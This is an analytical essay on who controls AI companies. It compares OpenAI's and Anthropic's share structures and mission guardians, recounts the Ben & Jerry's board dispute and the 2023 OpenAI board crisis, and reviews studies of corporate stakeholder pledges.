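OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a public share sale in June 2026. It said it might wait to go public because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). According to EconoTimes, by December it was aiming for the first half of 2027 and had lowered its fundraising targets after investors showed less interest than expected.

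A sale need not weaken the Foundation's control, since OpenAI can sell ordinary shares without changing the Class N shares. Not For Private Gain calls for the company to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive. Bracy and Aguilar have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share sales, to make OpenAI disclose the risks that its structure poses to investors. Full disclosure might strengthen the mission-only clause. People who bought shares after reading that safety decisions would ignore their returns would struggle to claim that the directors had betrayed them, much like the investors in Friedman's hospital example.

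Some shareholders may sue anyway, because a listing on a national exchange will lower the stake they need to sue over the balancing duty to $2 million. Without a listing, they would need a $25 billion stake at a $1.25 trillion valuation. An investor who lost money when OpenAI delayed a model could then argue that section 365 required the company to give shareholders' interests some weight in the decision, and a Delaware judge might have to decide whether the charter clause or the statute prevails.

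## How is control of Anthropic divided between its trust, founders and investors?

Anthropic relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than a nonprofit parent, to guard its mission. The trust has the right to elect a majority of the company's directors, while the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. People who have bought shares since Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 cannot outvote the founders, however many shares they own. This arrangement protects the mission well against investors but less well against the founders, who can apparently overrule the trust if employees support them.

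### Five classes of shares

A company must file a registration statement before it can sell shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, lists five classes of common stock. The terms are almost the same in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on November 17, shortly before the listing. The table adds details from Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) and Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). General votes are votes on matters put to shareholders as a whole, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose.

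| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but at most 49.9% of general votes in total while Class F exists | Full | No conversion into another class |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None | Holder loses it on joining a competitor |
| F | The founders' company, which has the only share | 50.1% of general votes | None | When fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
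| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None | No expiry date |

Anthropic's Class N shares are almost the opposite of OpenAI's, which give the OpenAI Foundation its control. The partners hold Class N shares, and so does Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which has 846.8 million. Lichtenberg puts the fund's stake at about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in total. Each of the seven founders owns around 240 million Class A shares, so together they own about 10% of the company. The November amendment proposed selling 825 million shares, or about 5%, to the public.

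Anthropic warned that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote. The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, on that committee.

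Investors still bought the shares, and the final offer price was $83, above the $70 to $78 range in the November amendment. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company downplayed its willingness to pay real costs for safety. Some buyers may have expected the founders to use their control to make more money, as founders of other technology companies have done.

### What the trust can do

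Anthropic says it created the trust to help ensure that it responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation. It wants the trustees to be "financially disinterested" and to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees, who include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, hold no equity in the company (Anthropic, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, owns a large stake in the company it oversees.

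The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant in late October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are Bernanke, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them is known for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds may be good at recognising a conflict of interest, but they will have to rely on others to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

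Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). This makes it hard for founders or investors to fill the trust with allies, but it also means that nobody outside the trust has a routine way to replace trustees who neglect their job.

Accounts differ on whether the trust can block company decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that it can. But Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the registration statement explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice, so they would normally need the board to block a decision for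 them.

Anthropic must also tell the trust in advance about certain actions. Under the charter it adopted in September 2026, these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. The notice presumably gives the trust time to act through its directors.

### Three directors or a majority?

In October 2026, the trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven authorised seats. Reed Hastings (co-founder of Netflix), Chris Liddell (a former White House official) and Vas Narasimhan (chief executive of the drug company Novartis) held three of these, and the fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Reports that the trust elects three directors and reports that it elects a majority of the board were therefore both right at that time.

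When Narasimhan joined the board on April 14, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. That majority lasted only until Kreps left the following month. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes the announcement in a discussion of how much influence the trust has.

Because the trustees had not filled their fourth seat, the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. The other three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. According to loops, the September charter let the chief executive break a tie, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Until the trustees filled the seat, Dario Amodei could therefore decide any question on which the trust's three directors disagreed with the other three.

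### The founders' share

*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic was preparing to give its founders extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure. Anthropic did this with a single Class F share, owned by a company called Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Tom Brown.

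Founders of technology companies often keep extra votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The extra votes are usually attached to the founder's shares, as with Zuckerberg's ten votes per share at Meta, so a founder who sells enough shares loses control. Anthropic's Class F share keeps its 50.1% regardless of how many shares the company issues or the founders own. A founder could give away 98% of her other shares and keep her say in how Founder LLC votes, and each of the seven has pledged to give away 80%.

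If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, in the same proportions. With seven founders and a yes-or-no question, this can happen only if someone abstains or a place is empty. Suppose that 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal. Its total support depends on what the founders do with Class F:

founders united against it: 49.9% × 60% ≈ 30%

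founders deadlocked: 50.1% × 60% + 49.9% × 60% = 60%

A deadlock would therefore leave the decision to the Class A shareholders, though the founders could still vote their own Class A shares.

The Class F share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days. Founders can name ranked successors and keep the names confidential (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). The public does not know who would replace a departed founder. Lichtenberg describes the 90-day rule as counting only the original seven, so successors probably cannot keep the share in existence on their own.

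Dina also reports that the founders' group leaves out Ben Mann, who helped start Anthropic in January 2021 and still runs part of it. Anthropic called him a co-founder in an announcement on October 14, twelve days before it filed a document that excludes him from the vote. A spokesperson told the *San Francisco Standard* that his role had not changed and that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". Dario Amodei spoke of seven co-founders in 2024, so the exclusion may not be new.

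### Who can remove the trust?

For years outsiders could not tell how secure the trust was, because Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust on undisclosed terms. If the required majority was low, investors could have removed the trust the first time it cost them money.

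In a May 2026 paper, Fried and Reiter compared Anthropic's structure with OpenAI's and judged Anthropic's the better model. Fortune reports that the key difference was a "kill switch", which let a supermajority of Anthropic's investors terminate the trust. Such a switch makes it possible to remove a mission guardian that fails. But investors are the people a guardian is most likely to have to resist, and they may also call it a failure when it does its job.

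The September charter contained no mechanism for abolishing the trust without its consent. As loops explains, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, along with supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. He concluded that any such mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

Anthropic made that agreement public on October 26, when it filed the trust and founder agreements with its registration statement. Mowshowitz, who read the statement in detail, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The cover page is consistent with his reading, because it describes a class of employee shares that can vote only on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections.

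The two accounts of the override probably differ because they describe Anthropic at different dates. Fried and Reiter wrote five months before the registration statement, when the founders' Class F share and the employees' Class E shares did not exist. The listing gave the founders a majority of general votes and gave employees a vote of their own. On the best available reading, outside investors can no longer remove the trust by themselves, and the founders would need the employees' support to do so.

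That makes employees important in any dispute between the founders and the trust, although Class E stock pays them nothing and will rarely be used. Employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock, which prevents rivals from gaining influence over the trust by hiring Anthropic's staff but also takes the vote away from critics who move to another AI company.

The September charter implied that the trust had signed a Voting Agreement, which loops thought might oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Rijo's list of the filed documents includes a stockholders' agreement but nothing called a voting agreement. The stockholders' agreement may have replaced the Voting Agreement, in which case outsiders can now check what it requires.

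### If investors want a delayed model released

In the earlier example, a company's safety staff want six months to study a finished model. If that company were Anthropic, its board might agree to wait, with the founders' support, while other shareholders wanted to launch now for the expected $10 billion.

These shareholders could put a proposal to a vote, but they would lose even if all of them supported it, because the founders have 50.1% of the votes before counting their own Class A shares. They could not replace the directors either, because the trust chooses most of them and the founders' votes decide who fills the other seats. A hostile bidder who bought every Class A share on the market would face the same obstacles. Investors also could not end Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation by themselves, since the board has to propose that change and the founders could reject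 it.

If the founders deadlocked, investors would have their best chance of winning general votes and could elect up to three directors. The trust's four directors would still outnumber the investors' directors if the trustees had filled all four seats.

A shareholder with $2 million of stock could sue, but the lenient test for a public benefit corporation's balancing decisions would probably protect the board. No group of outside investors could compel the board to launch, but investors could sell their shares. A falling share price would reduce the value of employees' holdings and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, so the board might still feel pressure to launch.

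### If the trustees want to stop a launch

Suppose instead that the founders want to launch the model and the trustees want to stop it. Anthropic's trustees would have to work through the board, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could directly halt a release at OpenAI.

The trustees first need to hear about the danger. In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell, both appointed by the trust. If the staff's warning reaches them, they can tell the other directors and perhaps the trustees. The charter's advance notice requirement may not help, because releasing a model to customers is different from transferring the model itself.

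The trust's appointees on the board would then have to vote for a delay. They owe their duties to the company, not to the trustees, and might decide the launch was worth the risk. If all four wanted to wait, they would outvote the other three. If one of the trust's seats were empty, the vote would be three to three. Dario Amodei could then approve the launch, provided the tie-break survived the listing and he had no conflict of interest.

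The trustees could fill the empty seat or replace a director who disagreed with them. But they would need to find someone qualified who was willing to join the board and immediately oppose its chief executive, perhaps with only a week before the launch. The trust would be much better prepared if it had filled all its seats with directors who understand AI safety before the warning arrived.

Even if the trustees won the vote, the founders could ask employees to help them overrule the trust. Employees might know more about the danger than the trustees do, and refuse. But many presumably own ordinary shares too, and might gain from the launch. They might also trust the founders they work with over trustees they have never met. The result could depend on whether the safety staff had told other employees about their findings.

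### Does this protect the mission or the founders?

Anthropic's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as KSL reports. What they gave up is evidence for this view. They let a trust they do not elect choose most of the board, and the Class F share pays them nothing. The share also makes the trust safer from investors, who could apparently have abolished it with a large enough majority before the listing but would now need the founders' help.

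The founders still have a lot of money at stake. At $83 a share, each founder's 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion, and giving away 80% would leave each with about $4 billion. Together, the seven own 10% of the company, which would entitle them to about $1 billion of the expected gain from the hypothetical launch, or $200 million after their gifts. Like other shareholders, they would bear very little of the $50 billion of expected harm to outsiders. People this rich may care less about another $200 million than about staying ahead of competitors, or they may sincerely believe that staying ahead makes the world safer. A pledge to give away shares would not correct that belief if it is wrong.

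Anthropic gave the 50.1% to the founders, let them choose their successors in secret and put a founder on the nominating committee. If the only aim had been to keep investors from interfering, it could have given the 50.1% to the trust, whose members own no shares. Rijo reports that two charities have also given Dario Amodei irrevocable authority to vote their shares, so shares can go to charity without their votes. These choices are easier to explain as protecting the founders than as protecting the mission.

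Giving the trust full control would be risky because its part-time members know less about the technology than the founders do, and nobody could correct their mistakes. Dividing power also makes it harder for either group to abandon the mission alone. For example, the founders cannot drop the company's public benefit status unless the board proposes it, and the trust chooses most of the board. But the division is uneven because the founders also run the company and will usually know about a decision long before the trustees do.

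Investors have often done well when founders kept control. According to Ritter's data, reported by Lichtenberg, technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This does not prove that founder control improved the results, because successful founders are better able to demand extra votes. Investor returns also don't measure whether anyone outside the company was safer.

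The trust should become more powerful as founders leave, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough of them have gone. KSL reports that the board will at that point split into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms. If the trust had also lost its share by then, a hostile buyer would need to win two annual elections to gain a majority of the board. The charter's public benefit provisions would still bind the new directors, but mostly by requiring them to balance competing interests. Many of the riskiest decisions about AI may come while the founders are still there, and the trustees will need four directors willing to oppose the founders on those decisions.

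## What happened when mission boards clashed with investors?

Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI each had a board that investors did not choose and that had the power to put a mission ahead of profit. Both boards lost when they used that power openly. Ben & Jerry's independent directors tried to end sales of its ice cream in Israeli-controlled territories, and the company's owner, Unilever, made those sales permanent. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, who was back as chief executive five days later. Fried and Reiter (2026) conclude in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that mission guardians can be worse than useless. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that both boards had enough power to start a conflict but too little to prevail.

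### Ben & Jerry's independent board

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to a board of 11 directors, nine of them independent. The independent directors elected their own successors, and only a majority of them could have one removed, so Unilever could not replace them even though it owned every share.

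The board had authority over only a few subjects. It had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the brand's integrity, and it could block a trademark licence that a majority reasonably thought inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom all staff ultimately reported.

For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disagreements private. The board says its objections in 2008 persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors thought closing it would devastate the local economy.

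The public fight was about sales in Israeli settlements. Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, in Israel and in territories it controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan to end sales in the settlements. Zinger could hardly comply, because Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of their location. On July 19, 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

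The chief executive added a sentence to the announcement promising that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors were in charge of the brand, but the people who ran its website worked for Unilever's chief executive. The directors told NBC that they had not agreed to the added sentence, and accused Unilever of violating the acquisition agreement.

The State Department criticised the boycott movement, senators called for an investigation, and at least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor whose fund was buying Unilever shares, advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined the company's board in July 2022.

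By then Unilever had settled with Zinger. In June 2022, six months before his licence was due to expire, it gave him the right to run the business in Israel and the territories indefinitely under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. As an owner rather than a licensee, he no longer needed Ben & Jerry's consent to continue.

Fried and Reiter describe this as the opposite of what the directors wanted. That is fair with regard to sales, although sales would also have continued if the board had done nothing. By suing, the directors did get Unilever to agree to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, and later to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers or on direct help for them. The two sides then disagreed about those payments, and an arbitrator ruled that Unilever had reasonably rejected the first groups the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal,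 had chosen.

### How the owner emptied the board

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, in December 2025. As it took over, Magnum amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two directors the owner had appointed.

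The former directors challenged these changes in a lawsuit they had begun in 2024, which also accused Unilever of censoring the company's statements about Gaza and Donald Trump. Unilever denied the censorship. On August 21, 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). The directors can still contest the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments. But the judge found that the limited powers of the board, which the 2000 agreement had made responsible for the mission, "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (quoted in Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026).

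Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) describes their experience in fields including civil rights, economic equity and free speech, so they appear qualified, but the way they were appointed is disputed. The original rules let independent directors choose new ones, but none remained to do so. According to *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen, who no longer has a formal role at the company, argued that it had added the three improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement.

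The charitable foundation that the company used to fund with about $5 million a year says it will close by the end of 2026. Unilever stopped the funding in 2025, saying that the trustees had resisted basic oversight. *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns* (Brady, 2026) reports that Magnum disputes the foundation's account. It also reports that the brand's sales grew by about 9% in the first nine months of 2026, so the fight has not visibly put customers off.

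Cohen and the brand's new owner, Magnum, disagree about whether the social mission survives. In The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026), Cohen accuses Magnum of stopping the brand from criticising Trump, while Magnum says that Ben & Jerry's remains a "bold voice for social justice". The company still supports refugees in Britain and buys fair trade sugar. An owner can easily accept these causes, but Unilever agreed to an independent board because the founders' company expected harder cases.

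### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit directors had far more legal power than Ben & Jerry's directors did. In 2023 they fully controlled the for-profit subsidiary and apparently had no duty except to the mission. Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion, but had no seat on the board. OpenAI had warned all investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

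On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board during a call. The four were Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Greg Brockman, the chair, was not on the call and left the company the same day. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the announcement, which said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples.

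Early press accounts mostly described a struggle between people who feared AI and people who wanted to sell it. Fried and Reiter also think safety was at least part of the reason for the conflict. Gioino (2026) reports in *Harvard Law* that former directors gave a somewhat different emphasis at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, where they testified that Altman had misled them. Their testimony is one side's account, but it fits the board's original statement and an earlier complaint that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release only after the fact. On this account, the directors acted less to stop a particular dangerous model than because they had concluded that they could not oversee a chief executive whose information they did not trust, which would be a serious problem for any board, with or without a mission.

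Microsoft publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI while privately pressing for Altman's return. Other investors, led by Thrive Capital, also pressed for his return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". The director was probably right about the board's legal duty, but the reply gave the staff little reason to stay.

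On Sunday the board named Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive, and Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on Friday, and Sutskever himself.

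The board gave in on Wednesday. Altman returned as chief executive, every director except D'Angelo agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

Investors came close to losing everything, but the crisis did them no obvious lasting damage, and three years later OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The mission probably suffered more. The directors who had distrusted Altman were gone, Altman was still in charge, and any later director would know what had happened to them. Fried and Reiter add that safety-minded researchers, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left to start competing companies. These departures are weaker evidence of harm to the mission than they seem, because both had signed the letter demanding Altman's return and may have left for other reasons. Their leaving may also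 have made OpenAI less safe without making AI as a whole more dangerous.

### Guardians who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter call mission guardians "agents without principals", because neither investors nor the people the guardians are supposed to protect can dismiss them. A company also can't pay guardians for success, because nobody can measure benefit to humanity the way a share price measures returns. Most critics conclude that guardians will do too little, since founders, investors and employees with shares will all push them towards profit. Fried and Reiter agree this may happen but warn that guardians may also do too much. In the worst case, guardians harm investors and also set back their own mission. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and say it happened at both companies.

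Berle's worry about managers with power and no enforceable responsibility reasonably extends to people whom a company appoints because they will resist its owners. Magnum now alleges that Mittal was abusive to colleagues and fostered a toxic culture, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation and says they are discrediting her for supporting Palestinian rights. The 2000 agreement left such complaints to her fellow independent directors, who might have been too loyal to her, or too hostile to the owner, to judge fairly.

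A vague mission makes the problem worse. Fried and Reiter argue that Ben & Jerry's historical mission was about sustainable farming, charity and keeping growth hormones out of milk, and that taking sides over Israel went beyond it. They note that the company's articles called the mission "nonpartisan". But the same articles promised to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities", and a director could sincerely find almost any political cause in those words. A duty to ensure that AI benefits all of humanity is at least as broad. A guardian whose only task was to stop dangerous releases would have less room to start disputes over other issues.

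Fried and Reiter would let a large majority of investors remove the guardians, as Anthropic's investors could before its listing. They concede that this also makes guardians more likely to do too little. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of these disputes. Readers should know this when weighing his account of who was to blame, but it is no reason to dismiss the argument.

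### Three companies are very few

Fried and Reiter say that only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit. They leave out the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk because the charitable bodies that control them mainly want the company to make money. They also leave out Bosch and Patagonia, which have no outside investors to override. These exclusions are sensible, but they leave only three cases. The guardians failed at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, and Anthropic's have not yet had a public fight with investors.

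Public disputes are also a poor sample of what guardians do, because outsiders seldom hear about it when an owner backs down quietly. The Waterbury factory case is known mainly because the board described it in a lawsuit fourteen years later, and OpenAI's current safety committee had requested two delays before its chair mentioned them in testimony. If guardians win more often in private than in public, a study of public disputes will understate how effective they are. Ben & Jerry's board went 21 years before its first open break with Unilever, which is longer than many ordinary boards go without a crisis.

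Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if investors had appointed the directors. They are probably right, but such directors would have avoided the fight over Israel by renewing the licence, and would have had little reason to risk the company over a doubt about its chief executive. Mission boards are supposed to cause conflicts that obedient boards do not, and the comparison shows that they do, but not whether those conflicts are worth having.

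### How much did Unilever lose?

The claim that the boycott cost Unilever billions of dollars is weak. Fried and Reiter report that the company's shares lost almost $10 billion in value over a very short period in July 2021. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, so its shares fell 6% to 7%. They acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results around the same time, and they cite a news story whose headline attributes the fall to rising commodity prices.

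Gioino gives a larger loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. She also writes that the shares fell by more than a fifth in six months, which would be a loss of over $30 billion from the same starting value. Different dates or currencies might explain the gap. More importantly, neither account separates the effect of the boycott from the many other things that can move a share price in six months. A better estimate would at least compare Unilever with similar companies that had no dispute about Israel.

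The state pension funds can't have caused much of the fall by selling. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever stock, less than 0.1% of the company. Gioino puts the total at almost $1 billion across seven states, though she names only six. Even that is under 1% of the company. Jope's departure also has another likely explanation. The Reuters headline that Fried and Reiter cite links it to a "GSK debacle", his failed attempt to buy the drug company GSK's consumer health business.

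The dispute brought Unilever legal fees, took up managers' time and angered politicians. The resulting costs may well have exceeded what Unilever earned from ice cream in Israel, and may also have encouraged it to get rid of Ben & Jerry's. Inklebarger reports that Unilever kept just under 20% of Magnum, Ben & Jerry's new owner, so it still bears a share of any losses that Ben & Jerry's directors cause Magnum. Fried and Reiter therefore go too far when they say that the separation shields Unilever and its investors from any further harm.

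### Bad execution or a bad structure?

The OpenAI directors made mistakes that had little to do with their legal position. They surprised the company's most important partner, offered the staff no evidence, and chose an interim chief executive who sided with Altman within three days. One of the four directors who had dismissed Altman then also changed sides. An investor-appointed board that removed a popular chief executive in this way might also have faced a revolt.

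A more careful board could have prepared a detailed account of Altman's conduct, found a successor who would stand by the decision and spoken to senior staff before firing him. It is hard to know whether this would have worked. Employees held stakes in the for-profit subsidiary, so many of them stood to lose money if the company collapsed, whatever the evidence showed. Consulting staff early might also have warned Altman and given Microsoft time to organise against the board.

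Fried replies that a governance arrangement has to work for decades, under people its designers never met. He told Gioino that he was judging the results, not calling the OpenAI directors bad people. That is a good argument against a structure that needs unusually skilful directors. But a structure can't be blamed for everything its first, inexperienced users get wrong, and the single case at OpenAI is not enough to tell how much the structure and the directors each contributed. The directors' handling of the dismissal probably explains why they lost so completely and so fast, but not why 700 people could credibly threaten to leave.

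### Too much power or too little?

The same events can support the opposite conclusion, that the guardians were too weak. Ben & Jerry's directors had formal control of the mission, while Unilever controlled the money, the staff and the assets it handed to Zinger. In spring 2025, van den Hoek's *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* still found the independent board's protected membership "surprisingly resilient" and much more effective than the promises in the merger contract. By January 2026, Magnum had emptied the board by changing the bylaws. Fried and Reiter recognise that the directors may therefore have been accountable to the owner all along, but answer that the change may prove unlawful and that for over four years both sides behaved as if the owner had no such power.

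Nobody could vote out OpenAI's directors, and they had the legal power to decide who ran the company. They lost because 700 employees threatened to leave rather than work for the board's choice, and Microsoft had the money to hire them all. Fried and Reiter accept that this threat defeated the board. They expect the same threat, stronger competition and the Foundation's financial stake to restrain OpenAI's present directors, so they too think that guardians are more likely to do too little than too much in the short run.

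The two readings are compatible. A board can have the power to make a very costly decision but not to make it last, which is bad for both investors and the mission. Investors may lose money in the fight, while the mission's guardians lose their seats and their cause. Either removing the guardians' power or giving them what they lacked would avoid this. At Ben & Jerry's, they lacked protection against bylaw changes and the right to sue on the company's behalf. At OpenAI, they lacked support among the staff, which no charter can provide.

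Neither board tried to stop the release of a dangerous product, so neither case shows directly what would happen if a board delayed a finished AI model. Employees would find a six-month delay easier to accept than the loss of a chief executive they admired, and some of them would have requested it. The directors could also show staff the test results, whereas OpenAI's board in 2023 gave them only a sentence accusing the chief executive of a lack of candour. But if most of the team disagreed and a partner offered to hire them, they could leave and build another model elsewhere, even if the board withheld the first.

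## Do companies that promise to serve stakeholders behave differently?

Companies that promise to serve stakeholders mostly seem to treat them no better than other companies do. The same appears to be true of companies whose directors have explicit legal permission to consider stakeholders' interests. Some studies find a difference, but it is usually small, and part of it existed before the company made its promise.

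The mission guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI were unusual because investors did not choose them. At most companies that say they care about stakeholders, shareholders still elect the whole board. These companies have only signed a pledge, gained permission to consider stakeholders under a state's constituency statute, or become a public benefit corporation (PBC). Hundreds of companies fall into at least one of these groups, so researchers can compare large samples instead of relying on three cases.

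### The selection problem

Companies decide for themselves whether to sign a pledge or adopt a label, and those that do may have been different all along. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 companies have careful managers and a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, while the other 800 have a 10% chance. A new label attracts 150 of the careful companies and 50 of the others, and changes nothing about how any of them work. The expected accident rates are:

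with the label: (150 × 2% + 50 × 10%) / 200 = 4%

without the label: (50 × 2% + 750 × 10%) / 800 = 9.5%

A researcher who compared labelled and unlabelled companies would find that the labelled ones had less than half the accident rate, even though the label hadn't prevented any accidents. Selection can also make a label look useless when it does some good, if companies with bad records adopt it to repair their reputations.

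Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing companies of similar size in the same industry, but they have no data on whether a chief executive is sincere. Checking whether a company improves after adopting the label works better, though a company may adopt the label just when it was going to change anyway.

### What the Roundtable's signatories put in writing

A chief executive who planned a major change in how the company treats workers and customers would normally take the plan to the board. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *Was the Business Roundtable Statement on Corporate Purpose Mostly for Show?*, therefore contacted the press offices of 173 companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign the 2019 statement. Of the 48 that gave a clear answer, 47 named the chief executive and one named the board.

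About 70% of the companies did not reply, which is the survey's most obvious weakness. The Society for Corporate Governance also disputed the inference drawn from the lack of board approval, in *BRT Statement of Corporate Purpose* (Morrison, 2020). Two companies told Bebchuk and Tallarita that signing only affirmed what they already did, and a statement like that hardly needs a board vote. The survey is therefore good evidence that most of the executives who answered expected no major change, but it doesn't show whether their companies were already treating people well.

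Bebchuk and Tallarita reviewed more than 600 documents from the 128 listed American companies that had signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose (*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, 2022). In the two years after the statement, 105 of these companies updated their governance guidelines, which set out what the board is for. Nine changed the wording about corporate purpose, and 57 kept an explicit commitment to shareholders. When Apple updated its guidelines on the statement's first anniversary, it kept a sentence about serving shareholders' long-term interests, with no mention of anyone else's.

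Shareholders at 26 of the companies submitted proposals about putting the statement into practice. All 26 companies opposed the proposals, and most said that signing the statement did not require any changes.

This study has no comparison group, and it examines companies' documents rather than their conduct. Almost 70% of the listed American signatories are Delaware companies, whose directors must by law serve shareholders whatever the chief executive has signed, so even a sincere company might have kept the old wording in its guidelines. But Delaware law lets a company link part of its directors' pay to workplace safety or pollution. Bebchuk and Tallarita found no signatory that had linked directors' pay to any stakeholder goal, and the companies commonly paid directors largely in shares.

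### Fines, ratings and Russia

In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023) compared 141 listed signatories with 3,961 other companies, which they weighted so that the two groups matched in market value, profitability, debt and several other respects. They looked up federal penalties of more than $5,000 in 2018, the year before the statement, and in 2020, the year after it.

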